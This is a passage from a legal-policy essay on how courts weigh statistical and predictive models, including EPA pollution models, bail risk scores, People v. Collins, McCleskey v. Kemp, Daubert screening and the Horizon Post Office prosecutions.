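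After the decision, people who already had the foam in their walls still did not know whether it was safe. Months later the CPSC (1983) still considered the insulation hazardous and told its staff to monitor production, sales and complaints.

### A power station beside a lake

In the formaldehyde case a court rejected a model that supported stricter regulation, whereas the model in the Sixth Circuit's *State of Ohio v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1986) had led EPA to loosen its limits. The case concerned sulphur dioxide from two power stations on Lake Erie, near Cleveland. EPA first set limits using the Urban RAM model, but the electricity company used pollution measurements to show that the model's predictions were too high. EPA then switched to another model, CRSTER, and raised the limit for one of the stations from 1.43 to 5.65 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million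 units of heat from its fuel.

Several states and a lung association objected that nobody had tested CRSTER at these sites. They disputed the assumption that smoke would spread beside Lake Erie much as it had at four other power stations where EPA had tested the model. Everyone agreed that the lake had a significant effect, but the size of the effect was unknown. The court ordered EPA to check the model against measurements from the two sites.

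EPA could have met this demand. The judges estimated that a test would need at least a year of data, and the company had already tested the earlier model at the same stations. EPA had relied on measurements to abandon a strict model, then adopted a more lenient one without checking it against measurements.

The existing tests gave further reason for doubt, because CRSTER consistently predicted too little pollution for an area's second-worst day of the year. That day determined compliance, since federal law allowed the air to exceed the 24-hour limit once a year. A model can be roughly right in general and still predict that day's pollution poorly.

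EPA could point to some experience of the model near a shore, because one of the four test sites was on Cape Cod Bay. The judges did not discuss the results from that site separately. They also described the new limits as allowing 400% more pollution, when the limits had risen to about four times their old level, which is roughly 300% more. This error does not affect their argument.

In a second opinion in August 1986, the Sixth Circuit said that not every model needs testing at every site. It sent the matter back to EPA because this model was untested beside the lake and the agency had reversed its earlier position. In two 1980 cases, the same court had also distinguished between models, accepting some of EPA's modelling and rejecting some. In *Cincinnati Gas & Elec. Co. v. Costle*, it approved EPA's use of modelled rather than measured pollution to decide that an area failed the federal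 standard. In *Columbus & S. Ohio Elec. Co. v. Costle*, it upheld such a finding for one Ohio county and struck one down for another, where EPA had used a model that the court had already found partly invalid.

### Selenium in sewage sludge

The dispute in *Leather Industries v. EPA* is sometimes hard to recognise as the rejection of a model. EPA set limits on ten metals in treated sewage sludge, which farmers and gardeners use as fertiliser. For each metal, the agency modelled 14 ways in which sludge could harm people or the environment and calculated a safe level. It also surveyed existing sludge and found the concentration that 99% of it did not exceed. Sludge had to meet the lower of the two numbers to qualify as "clean" and escape further controls, and for selenium the lower number came from the survey.

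The D.C. Circuit (1994), a federal appeals court, held that Congress had told EPA to base its limits on risk. The survey showed how much selenium the sludge contained, but not how much was dangerous. EPA called the lower limit a margin of safety, but the judges said it still had to justify that margin with evidence of risk.

EPA met this demand within a year by returning to its own model, so on this point the court's ruling gave the model more influence. EPA's *Standards for the Use or Disposal of Sewage Sludge* (1995) raised the selenium limit for clean sludge to the modelled safe level of 100 milligrams per kilogram, which EPA had calculated from the danger to children aged one to six who swallowed undiluted sludge.

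The judges did reject one of the model's assumptions about selenium. EPA had assumed heavy public use even at sites where people were unlikely to spend much time. The assumption matters because a child who rarely visits a field cannot swallow much of its sludge. The court asked EPA to justify the assumption or change it for those sites. EPA could have tried to satisfy the court by collecting evidence of how people use the sites or by setting a separate limit for them.

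The judges made a similar objection on behalf of companies that sell heat-dried sludge. EPA had converted a safe total in the soil into a limit for each load by assuming that users would spread ten tonnes of sludge per hectare every year for a century. But EPA had data showing that users of heat-dried sludge apply less of it, for fewer years. The court allowed the agency to use broad rules for convenience, but not to ignore the data without explanation.

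The formaldehyde decision comes closest of the three to rejecting a model too readily, but even there the objection to the sample of homes was sound. In the other two, the judges asked for evidence or explanations that EPA could provide, and they gave the agency another chance. Agencies lost all three cases, so these decisions cannot show how often courts dismiss good models.

### What refusing a good model might cost

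The best-known estimate of what is lost when courts dismiss models comes from bail decisions. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on past cases and simulated what would have happened if it had decided whom to release. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study found that crime (here mostly missed court dates) could fall by up to 24.7% with the same number of people jailed, or the number jailed could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

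The possible gains were so large because judges did badly with high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more defendants, but they drew the extra ones from all risk levels instead of starting with the riskiest. Judges also seemed to pay too much attention to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offences and to treat low-risk people accused of serious offences as dangerous. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has suggested that judges do this because the current charge comes to mind most easily.

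No court has achieved these results. The researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, using the courts' random assignment of cases to judges. In an invented example, two judges each receive 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 20 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. If the lenient judge would also have released everyone the strict judge did, her ten extra releases account for the six extra missed dates, so about 60% of the people whom only the strict judge jails would have missed court.

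This method gives no information about the ten people whom even the lenient judge jailed. She may have seen something alarming that the records leave out. Kleinberg and colleagues sensibly tried several assumptions about such defendants, but part of the answer still depends on assumptions.

The simulation also assumes that the model makes every decision. In a real court, a judge could ignore its recommendation, perhaps in the cases where it was most useful. The model was also complex and learned its rules from data, whereas most courts with a risk tool use a simple points system. The 24.7% is therefore an estimate of what this particular model might achieve if it made every decision, not of what judges lose by ignoring the scores they have now.

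Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide only where judges made such mistakes improved the results. But letting it decide every case was better or worse depending on how one weighs jailing harmless people against releasing dangerous ones.

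### When refusal is sound judgment

Woods's own test can justify refusing a tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the Public Safety Assessment with judges deciding whether to release defendants on a signature or require a small or large cash payment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the tool made more mistakes than the judges and recommended cash bail too often. A judge in that court who ignored the tool would have followed the better forecaster, even if she did so only because she disliked computers.

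Researchers can check whether a bail judge's overrides are mistakes by comparing their results with what the tool would have achieved. Angelova and colleagues did this for 62 judges and found that some outperformed the tool. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. Less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address did not predict misconduct particularly well. The sample is small, but the results suggest that some judges override a score because they know something useful, while others are distracted by details that seem important.

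Regulatory cases rarely offer enough repeated decisions for this kind of comparison. A court can instead ask the parties to change the disputed input and run the model again. If the Canadian figures were a fair guide to American homes, choosing homes at random might have reduced the estimated extra exposure to formaldehyde by as much as two-thirds. If risk is proportional to dose, the predicted risk would have fallen by the same proportion, and the agency would have had to show that this smaller risk still justified a ban. If changing an input barely affects the result, a court would be mistaken to reject the model because of that input.

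The judge should also ask whether her objection applies equally to deciding without the model. Someone who rejects a bail score because nobody has tested it locally should want to know how accurate local judges are without it, but most courts do not record this. The comparison cannot settle every dispute, because some people would refuse to let a score decide a defendant's liberty even if it were more accurate than any judge.

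## The view that refusing a model can be right on moral grounds

A defence lawyer who says it is wrong to jail people because of a bail score could mean several things. She may think no score should decide whether a person goes to jail. She may accept scores in general but object to something the county built into this one, such as the extra point for defendants under 23. Or she may think the score predicts badly and that jailing people on a bad prediction is wrong.

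Better accuracy would answer only the complaint about bad predictions. If the county proved that its score was nearly perfect, a lawyer who thinks youth should not count against anyone would still object, since age may be one reason the score predicts so well. She is challenging an assumption, and the county could satisfy her by dropping the point it adds for youth, which would take the 22-year-old in the earlier example below the cut-off. A lawyer who rejects all scores would still object after this change, and she does not need to know how the formula works to do so.

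Critics often make several of these objections at once. Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, argues that sentencing people with tools that predict reoffending partly from demographic and socioeconomic facts violates the Equal Protection Clause, the US Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment. She calls it discrimination that the law otherwise condemns, "sanitized by scientific language". A state could avoid that objection by removing those facts from the tool. She also argues that the tools have limited precision, which a better tool might fix.

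Starr also objects to the outcome that the designers chose to predict. The tools estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime, but she says the right question is how a given sentence would change that likelihood. Suppose one man has a 60% chance of reoffending whether he gets prison or probation, while another has a 40% chance on probation and 20% after prison. The tool gives the first man the higher score, although prison would lower only the second man's risk. A judge who just wants to keep dangerous people off the streets for a few years may still find the score useful, so whether it is the right score depends on what the judge thinks the sentence is for.

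### Judging a person by what others did

The best-known moral argument against risk scores starts from the principle that a court should judge a person on what he did. A risk score depends largely on what other people did, because its designers base it on records of what past offenders went on to do. On this view, a score should not determine what happens to him.

The obvious reply is that judges generalise from groups too. A judge who releases a man because he has a steady job and a family relies on a belief about how such men behave. Her group is less clearly defined than the tool's, and she has probably never counted how many of its members came back to court. Even Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, a famous attack on the use of probability in trials, accepts that all factual evidence is ultimately statistical, because every conclusion from it requires some inference, if only that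 things are usually what they seem.

Judges cannot predict anything without generalising, so individual treatment cannot mean avoiding generalisations altogether. It might mean considering details that the tool leaves out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse and a gang tattoo as examples of details that a judge can notice but a tool usually cannot capture, though they add that a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own tiredness can mislead her. This version of the argument is about accuracy. If the extra details improve the judge's predictions, the tool lacks useful information. If they don't, it is hard to see what the defendant gains from her attention, apart from a sense of being heard.

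A more promising version distinguishes a person's conduct from things he can't control. It would let a formula count a missed court date but not the defendant's age, so a lawyer who holds this view has to find out what is in the formula. This version can also create unfairness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that tools which ignore gender may overestimate women's risk of reoffending. A woman who spends longer in prison for that reason could fairly complain that the court had judged her by what men did.

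The force of the argument also depends on the decision. A verdict is about a past act, so the jury should judge the defendant on what he did. A sentence is partly about the past act and partly about the future. A bail decision is mostly about the future, and a judge who must predict whether a defendant will return to court has to use some generalisation about similar defendants. There is a serious case that the state should never jail an unconvicted person for what he might do, but it rules out jailing him on a judge's hunch as well as on a model's score.

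### Eighty per cent of the buses

Statistics seem least suitable for proving what a particular person did. Tribe discusses a well-known example in which a blue bus negligently runs someone down, and the only evidence about its owner is that the defendant operates 80% of the blue buses in town. In a civil case, the victim normally has to show only that her claim is more likely than not to be true. An 80% probability appears to be more than enough, yet many people feel that the company should not have to pay.

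Tribe's explanation is mostly practical. A victim who offers only the company's share of the buses as evidence has either not looked for better evidence, such as a witness, or has found some and withheld it. By the end of the trial, her failure to produce anything else may reasonably bring the probability that the company's bus was involved below 50%. If the share were enough to win, victims would stop looking for other evidence. The company with four-fifths of the buses would pay for every unexplained accident, however carefully its drivers drove, and its competitors would pay for none. Tribe would consider letting the victim win on statistics alone if she had a good reason for lacking other evidence, so he is not proposing a moral ban on them.

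Some philosophers have looked for a deeper difference. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that evidence against an individual needs a causal connection to what happened. A witness says the bus belonged to the defendant because she saw it, but the company's share of the buses has no such connection to the accident. David Enoch and his co-authors discuss a related test. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but the defendant would still have owned 80% of the buses. Both ideas help explain why a DNA match seems acceptable even though experts express its strength as a number. The DNA came from whoever left it at the scene, and if that had been somebody else, the profile would probably have been different.

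These ideas are less useful to opponents of bail scores. The defendant has not yet returned to court or absconded, so neither event can have caused any of the judge's evidence. At best, the habits that made him miss earlier court dates will also make him miss the next one, and the score already counts those missed dates. So if the score fails the philosophers' tests, the judge's impression of the defendant fails them too.

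### The case for a human decision-maker

Another argument is that a person should decide on punishment, even if a model would make fewer mistakes. When a court punishes someone, it condemns him as well as confining him. To treat him as an equal while doing this, the decision-maker must listen to his account and be open to changing her mind. A model can't do this because it only processes the inputs its designers chose.

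Tribe makes a version of this argument about juries, in reply to Finkelstein and Fairley's proposal that jurors use Bayes' theorem, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. He argues that a trial is a ritual as well as a search for the truth, and that jurors who thought they were carrying out a calculation would stop bringing their community's values to the verdict. He also objects to jurors expressing their doubt as a number. A jury that convicts when it is 95% sure of guilt openly accepts a 1 in 20 chance that the defendant is innocent. Tribe knows that juries convict innocent people anyway, but he sees a difference between making mistakes while trying to be certain and choosing an acceptable rate of mistakes in advance.

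The difference in attitude does little for an innocent defendant. A juror who convicts him without working out how unsure she is may be well below 95% sure of his guilt. Tribe also worries that people would take wrongful convictions less seriously if courts put numbers on them. He could be right, but he does not test this prediction about public opinion. Maths on Trial (2012), a blog whose authors also wrote a book about mathematics in court, replies that DNA analysis has made mathematics a permanent part of trials. This is probably right, but it doesn't show that Tribe was wrong about the harm mathematics could do.

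Delacroix (2018), in *Computer Systems Fit for the Legal Profession?*, makes a similar case about lawyers. People often need a lawyer when their sense of who they are is under threat. Someone accused of murder, for example, may struggle to be seen as anything except a "murderer". A lawyer who treats the client as an object or a child makes this worse and, Delacroix thinks, threatens the client's equal moral worth. She therefore rejects the assumption that replacing lawyers with machines is desirable whenever it makes legal services better and cheaper. She is arguing against Richard and Daniel Susskind, who think people mainly need "a reliable outcome" from professionals.

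The Susskinds' view is more attractive for a parking fine than for a murder charge. But Delacroix's argument is also harder to apply to judges, who are not there to help the defendant. A judge who sets bail in two minutes without looking up does not treat the defendant as an equal just because she is human, so Woods's demand for a comparison with the existing human process is fair here too. Defenders of human judges also can no longer claim that machines are unable to respond to what a person says, since a language model can question a defendant and reply to his answers. A better reason to insist on a human judge is that she can be held responsible. She has to defend her decision to an appeals court and to the public, which a model cannot do for itself.

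Even if the argument succeeds, it only rules out letting the model decide. Delacroix herself wants systems that help lawyers do their work well. A judge who reads a score and weighs it with everything else still makes the decision, unless she follows the score automatically. The score might also influence her less obviously. Starr reports an experiment with fictional cases suggesting that risk tools increase the weight people give to reoffending compared with other considerations in sentencing.

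### The multiplication in *People v. Collins*

Courts sometimes raise moral and technical objections in the same opinion. In June 1964 someone pushed an elderly woman to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. A neighbour saw a white woman with a blonde ponytail run out of the alley and get into a yellow car driven by a black man with a beard and moustache. Police later arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins. The victim could not identify Janet, and the defence cast doubt on the neighbour's identification of Malcolm, so the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor from a state college as a witness.

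The instructor explained the product rule. If several events are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not affect the probability of the others, the probability that they all occur is the product of their separate probabilities. The prosecutor then suggested six figures, which Tribe lists:

| Characteristic | Assumed probability |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 |
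| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with blonde hair | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |

Since 10 × 4 × 10 × 3 × 10 × 1,000 = 12,000,000, the prosecutor concluded that only one couple in 12 million would fit the description. He invited the jury to infer that there was one chance in 12 million that the defendants were innocent. The jury convicted them both.

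Malcolm appealed, and the Supreme Court of California overturned his conviction in *People v. Collins* (1968). The judges found no evidence for any of the six figures. The instructor had said that he could not give a probability for a car being yellow. The prosecutor had not shown that the characteristics were independent either, and some plainly were not, since most men with beards also have moustaches. If all of them do, the 1 in 4 for moustaches should be left out, and the result becomes one couple in 3 million.

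The judges also pointed out that the prosecutor had misunderstood his result. One in 12 million was the probability that a randomly chosen couple would fit the description, not the probability that a couple who fitted it were innocent. In Tribe's example, a population of 24 million couples would contain about two who fitted the description, so each would have roughly an even chance of being innocent.

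In an appendix, the court calculated the chance that a second couple fitted the description, given that at least one did. If the population contains an average of m matching couples, the chance of having none is about e^(−m) and the chance of having exactly one is about m × e^(−m), where e is approximately 2.718. The chance of a second couple is then:

(1 − e^(−m) − m × e^(−m)) ÷ (1 − e^(−m))

With 12 million couples and the prosecutor's figure, m is 1 and the chance of a second match is 0.264 ÷ 0.632, or about 42%. Dropping the moustache factor raises m to 4 and the chance to about 93%. The court's calculation also depends on a weak assumption about how many couples might have been at the scene, a number the judges admitted nobody could determine. With 3 million couples, the prosecutor's figure would give only a 12% chance of a second match, which is still far higher than one in 12 million.

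A later prosecutor could meet these objections with better evidence. In 2008 the same court accepted the product rule for calculating the odds of a DNA match, according to Prison Legal News' *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated DNA “Match” Statistics*. But the *Collins* judges also called the prosecutor's "entire enterprise" misguided. They said no formula could establish whether the witnesses had seen correctly or the robber had worn a false beard, and that the chance of such errors "obviously cannot be quantified". More data about beards and yellow cars would not answer that objection. The judges nevertheless said they had no general objection to mathematics in court.

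Tribe shows how a critic can use rough numbers to make the same point. Finkelstein and Fairley had imagined a murder in which the killer's knife bears a palm print like the defendant's. If jurors start with a 25% probability of guilt and one person in 1,000 has such a print, Bayes' theorem raises the probability to 99.7%. Tribe noticed that this leaves out the possibility that someone framed the defendant. He supposed a 10% chance of that, and a 10% chance that a guilty defendant would leave no matching print. The probability of guilt then falls to 75%:

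(0.9 × 0.25) ÷ (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.101 × 0.75) = 0.75

Nobody knows the true values of the two chances Tribe added, but his guesses show that leaving them out matters a great deal. Although he objected to trial by mathematics on moral grounds, he examined the formula closely enough to find its weakest assumption.

### A study the Supreme Court accepted and set aside

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the defendant used statistics to argue that race had affected his death sentence. A Georgia jury had convicted McCleskey, a black man, of murdering a white police officer during a robbery. He relied on a study by David Baldus and colleagues of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. Defendants charged with killing white people received a death sentence in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for those charged with killing black people. In one of the study's models,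 which accounted for 39 non-racial factors, defendants with white victims were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those with black victims.

A federal trial judge examined the study in detail and rejected it. He found gaps in the data, and he noted that adding 20 variables to the largest model, which already had 230, considerably weakened the statistical significance of race. These concerns were reasonable, but he also misunderstood the model's r². It was between 0.46 and 0.48, so the model accounted for a little under half of the variation in sentences. He took this to mean that it failed to predict the outcome in half of the cases. But only 4% of black defendants and 7% of white defendants in the study received a death sentence. As with rare reoffending, a model that always predicted no death sentence would be right at least 93% of the time, even though its r² would be zero.

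The Supreme Court assumed that the study was statistically valid, without resolving these disputes, and ruled against McCleskey by five votes to four. Justice Powell wrote that McCleskey had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose, and that the study could show only a risk that race had played a part. A more accurate study of the same kind would therefore not have helped. McCleskey's own expert had testified that the models described averages and could not determine what happened in a particular case.

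Powell distinguished the case from others in which the Court had accepted statistics as proof of discrimination. In employment and jury-pool cases, one employer or commission makes many decisions using a fairly limited set of criteria, but Baldus had combined the decisions of hundreds of juries, each of which could consider almost anything about the defendant and the crime. An employer can also explain a disparity, while courts do not allow jurors to testify about their motives. Powell wanted "exceptionally clear proof" before inferring that anyone had abused the discretion on which criminal justice depends. He declined to assume that "what is unexplained is invidious", a line quoted in the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *McCleskey v. Kemp*.

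The rule against questioning jurors is just as much of a problem for a defendant, who cannot ask them whether race influenced them. The study was also more informative about McCleskey than Powell's reasoning suggests. Baldus placed McCleskey's case in the middle range of seriousness, where juries have the most room for choice. In that range, 34.4% of cases with white victims ended in a death sentence, compared with 14.4% of cases with black victims. If the victim's race explains the whole gap, about 20 of every 34 death sentences in the white-victim cases, or 58%, would not have been imposed had the victim been black. As with the buses, the statistics make it more likely than not that race made the difference, but they cannot identify the cases in which it did. A probability of 58% is not exceptionally clear proof, but a state might reasonably want more certainty that race did not make the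 difference before executing someone.

The demand for individual evidence protected the state in McCleskey's case, although it protects defendants when the prosecution relies on statistics. Tribe's approach is more favourable to defendants, because he would tentatively let them use probabilities to raise a reasonable doubt even where he would stop a prosecutor from using them to prove guilt. The Supreme Court's position also seems hard to reconcile with *State v. Loomis*, which allows judges to consult scores that are themselves based on groups. One possible defence is that a score is only one of many considerations, whereas McCleskey wanted to use his study to overturn a sentence.

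### When a moral objection avoids the model

A lawyer who can't follow a regression can always say that it is wrong to reduce people to numbers. *McCleskey* gives some support to the suspicion that moral and legal principles let lawyers avoid understanding a model, since five justices ruled against McCleskey without deciding whether the assumptions of the 230-variable study he relied on were sound. But courts often assume a disputed fact in one side's favour to see whether that side would lose anyway, and the justices gave reasons for thinking that McCleskey would. This practice can leave technical mistakes uncorrected, as when a footnote in the majority opinion repeated the trial judge's misreading of r².

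One way to identify an evasive objection is to ask the lawyer what change to the model would satisfy her. If she would accept a higher cut-off or the removal of age as an input, she has challenged an assumption. If nothing would satisfy her, she should object equally to a judge who makes the same prediction from the same facts, unless she can explain why it matters that a person made it. If she calls the score inaccurate and then, when shown that it is accurate, says that scores insult human dignity, accuracy was probably never her real concern.

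Moral objections are most useful when they expose a choice that looks technical. Suppose the county jails everyone with four points, of whom 30 in 100 would miss a court date. It then jails 70 people who would have turned up in order to prevent 30 missed dates, or more than two harmless people for each missed date. If M is the harm of a missed date and J is the harm of jailing someone needlessly, jailing a defendant with risk p makes sense only when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × J. The cut-off should therefore be:

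J ÷ (J + M)

If jailing a defendant who would have come to court is as bad as a missed court date, the cut-off is a 50% risk of missing court, and a defendant with a 30% risk is released. If it is four times as bad, the cut-off is 80%. A lawyer who says it is wrong to jail two people to make a third turn up is disputing how the county weighs these harms, even if she has never seen the formula.

The same reasoning applies to verdicts. Tribe describes a model by John Kaplan and Alan Cullison in which a juror rates each possible result of a trial from 0 to 1. In his illustration, she gives 1 to convicting a guilty person, 0 to convicting an innocent one, 2/3 to acquitting an innocent one and 1/2 to acquitting a guilty one. If p is the probability of guilt, convicting has an expected value of p, while acquitting has an expected value of p/2 + 2(1 − p)/3. Convicting has the higher expected value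 when p exceeds 4/7, or about 57%.

Few people would want a jury to convict someone who has a 43% chance of being innocent, even though the ratings that lead to this result look harmless. If the juror instead gave 0.95 to acquitting an innocent person and 0.9 to acquitting a guilty one, she would need to be about 90% sure of guilt to convict. Her discomfort with the 57% cut-off is a good reason to change the ratings.

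A lawyer still needs the county's figures to make the most of such an objection. If text reminders have cut the share of people with four points who miss court from 30 in 100 to 20, the county is now jailing four people who would have come to court for every missed date it prevents. This makes her moral case against the cut-off much stronger, but she will know it only if she asks which years the data came from.

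## The view that legal procedure forces an all-or-nothing answer

A judge who is only partly convinced by a model can rarely give it partial weight, because she must admit the expert's testimony or exclude it, and uphold a regulation or strike it down. Some scholars therefore attribute all-or-nothing responses to court procedure more than to judges' attitudes to computers. If they are right, a statistician who became a judge would soon rule in much the same way.

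### How doubt becomes a ruling

Diamond and Lempert (2025) point out in *How Experts View the Legal System's Use of Scientific Evidence* that scientists can entertain inconsistent theories without choosing among them, while a court has to resolve the case in front of it even if conflicting conclusions are plausible. Courts manage this with burdens of proof, which determine who loses when the evidence leaves a question open.

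Suppose a family sues a factory over solvent in their well, and their main evidence is a groundwater model. After hearing the evidence, the judge thinks there is a 45% chance that the solvent came from the factory. That falls short of the civil standard of proof, so the family gets nothing. If she had put the chance at 55%, the factory would have had to pay full damages, although she would have been about equally unsure.

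The burden of proof also determines how the judge's doubt appears to others. If she cannot tell whether the model is sound, she excludes it when the family has to prove that it is and admits it when the factory has to prove that it isn't. She seems sceptical in the first case and credulous in the second, although her opinion of the model is the same in both. Deference to agencies has a similar effect, because a judge's unresolved doubts about the model behind a federal rule count in the agency's favour.

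The parties add to the problem by keeping moderate opinions out of court. The family's modeller may believe that the factory supplied somewhere between 30% and 70% of the solvent. The family's lawyer would rather she said 60%, and the factory's lawyer will look for an expert who says that the model proves nothing. Diamond and Lempert describe a 1994 survey in which 57% of 85 expert witnesses agreed that lawyers urge their experts to be less tentative, while only 22% agreed that lawyers try to get experts to testify to material without a scientific basis. Lawyers apparently ask experts to leave out doubts more often than to make unscientific claims, but leaving out doubts is enough to turn a useful range into a number that looks decisive.

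This has limits. An expert who overstates her case may regret it under cross-examination. In Diamond and Lempert's own surveys, most experts considered the legal system at least somewhat successful in dealing with science, and those who had testified tended to be more positive. Professional witnesses were the most favourable group, but they are also the most likely to make a living from testifying.

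### Choosing between experts

Learned Hand, later one of the best-known American judges, described a deeper difficulty with asking jurors to choose between contradictory experts in a 1901 *Harvard Law Review* article on expert testimony. Courts call experts because jurors lack their knowledge, but jurors would need that knowledge to decide which expert is right. Hand proposed that a neutral expert, or a board of them, advise the jury on the general scientific propositions that applied to the case.

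The legal philosopher Scott Brewer returned to the problem in 1998, in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process*, and examined how a non-expert might choose between opposing experts. She could check the science herself, but then she would not need the experts. She could look for contradictions in their reasoning, but two incompatible theories may each be consistent. Credentials help little when both sides can hire a professor, and witnesses learn to appear confident. Brewer concluded that her choice is often arbitrary, even when she happens to pick the right expert, and that people whose rights depend on the result are owed a decision that is not arbitrary. He thought someone with both legal and scientific training should decide.

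Models make this worse by taking the argument further from everyday experience. Yellin's *Science, Technology, and Administrative Government* (1983) contrasts regulators of the 1930s, whose expertise came mostly from practical knowledge of an industry, with modern regulators, who have to solve the equations for how a pollutant spreads through air and water. Yellin argues that this insulates modern regulators' decisions from review by generalists.

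Yellin also doubts that handing the technical questions to a special institution would work, and his objection applies to Hand's board of experts. How much evidence of harm a regulator should demand depends partly on which mistake would be worse, and he thinks nobody can cleanly separate that ethical choice from the scientific one. An expert board that told a jury to assume there is no safe dose of a chemical would be giving it an ethical judgment as well as a scientific one.

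The same overlap means that a judge is less helpless than Hand and Brewer suggest. She needs no special training to question a value choice, such as the cut-off for a bail score. She can also sometimes assess a model without following its equations, by comparing its past predictions with what happened, as the judges did in the Lake Erie case. Dependence on experts is most serious for predictions that nobody can check in time, such as the number of cancers that a small exposure will cause over several decades.

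### Testing a model under *Daubert*

One of the *Daubert* factors is whether anyone can test, or has tested, the theory behind an expert's evidence. *Representation and Re-Presentation in Litigation Science* (Jasanoff, 2007) traces this factor to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that observations can never conclusively prove a theory but that an observation that conflicts with the theory's predictions can refute it. This factor suits a single claim, such as that a drug taken in pregnancy doubles the rate of a birth defect. Researchers can test that claim by comparing the babies of women who took the drug with those of women who did not.

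A model combines many claims, so a failed test is harder to interpret. Suppose the family's modeller assumes that the factory leaked 100 kilograms of solvent and that 2% of it reached the well. The model predicts 2 kilograms in the well, and measurements show 3. The model is wrong somewhere, but the test does not show where. The factory may have leaked 150 kilograms, or 3% of the solvent may have reached the well. Either correction gives 3 kilograms, but the first leaves 147 kilograms elsewhere in the ground and the second leaves 97, a difference that matters a good deal to the neighbours.

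The uncorrected model may also have been good enough for the case. If half a kilogram makes the water unsafe, the family should stop drinking it whether the true amount is 2 or 3 kilograms. Wagner and colleagues quote the statisticians' saying that "all models are wrong, but some are useful". A judge who considers only whether a model has passed its tests could exclude a useful one, or admit one that passed because its designers adjusted it to fit the data.

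Another *Daubert* factor is a method's rate of error, but a model may have no single rate, because it can be reliable in sandy soil and useless in clay. Matthew Swinehart argued in a 2008 law review note, cited by Wagner and colleagues, that *Daubert* is inadequate for judging the scientific models used in environmental lawsuits.

The Supreme Court did not require judges to be so rigid. Justice Blackmun, who wrote the *Daubert* opinion, warned that his list of factors was not a definitive checklist, but Jasanoff says it has worked very much like one in practice. This weakens the argument that procedure is entirely to blame, since the rule left judges room to adapt the test to a model and many seem not to have used it.

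Jasanoff objects mainly to the screening itself. A judge who screens an expert's evidence reviews it in isolation, before the other side has argued against it, although errors usually come to light when rival scientists argue. In her example, prosecutors introduced early DNA evidence in hundreds of cases, describing it as nearly infallible, before anyone challenged it seriously. Then, in *People v. Castro* (1989), expert witnesses for both sides met to settle their differences and uncovered major flaws in the laboratory's work. But they did this during a long pretrial hearing on whether to admit the evidence, so screening can evidently produce the kind of argument Jasanoff wants, provided that both sides can bring experts.

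American rule-makers are considering more screening of AI evidence. The judiciary's committee on evidence rules reviewed a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence on 7 May 2026, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). The National Law Review reports that the rule would require a party offering an AI system's output to show that it rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Because that party would bear the burden of proof, a judge who could not decide whether the requirement had been met would have to exclude the output.

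### Precedent and the English computer presumption

Other rules instead make trust the default. Diamond and Lempert describe a Pennsylvania murder case in which the defendant asked for a hearing on evidence that matched his teeth to bite marks on the victim. By then DNA tests had cleared people in at least 24 cases where prosecutors had used bite-mark evidence. The trial judge seemed ready to believe that dentists no longer generally accepted the method. She still refused the hearing, because Pennsylvania's *Frye* test applied only to novel techniques and courts had been admitting bite-mark evidence for years.

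An appeals court vacated her order in 2019, so the rule was less strict than she thought. But trial judges in several states have admitted bite-mark evidence despite strong reasons to doubt it, and Diamond and Lempert say that judges who admit such questionable methods are usually following an old precedent. A judge can therefore admit a method she distrusts.

Precedent could do even more damage with software than with bite-mark comparison, because a developer may rewrite a program every year, while teeth stay much the same. If a court approves the second version of a DNA program and later judges rely on that ruling to admit the fifth, they are admitting a version that no court has examined.

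English law goes further by presuming that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party who wanted to use a computer's records to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the records. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997 because it believed that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by data-entry mistakes. The present presumption replaced section 69 in 2000, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). If a defendant can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution has to prove that it worked.

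The Post Office prosecutions show how this can affect a defendant. Horizon, accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much money the branch should have. When a branch had less, the Post Office often treated the difference as theft or false accounting by the subpostmaster, who ran the branch under contract. Some of the shortfalls existed only in the software. A subpostmaster could deny taking the money, but she had to point to some sign of a fault, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults.

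According to *Technology in Disputes* (2025), an article by the law firm Mayer Brown, more than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. There had been 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. The average rose from about eight a year to more than fifty, which should have raised suspicion. If the Post Office had replied that better software was catching more thieves, that claim would have needed investigation. But each court was trying only one defendant and had little reason to count the others. Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in May 2024.

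The Horizon scandal is poor evidence of how courts treat a model's assumptions, because Horizon did not predict anything. The presumption covers only whether a computer worked properly. A bail score can be calculated correctly and still predict the wrong outcome because it is based on unrepresentative data. A court that used the presumption to accept the score's prediction would be extending the rule well beyond questions of malfunction.

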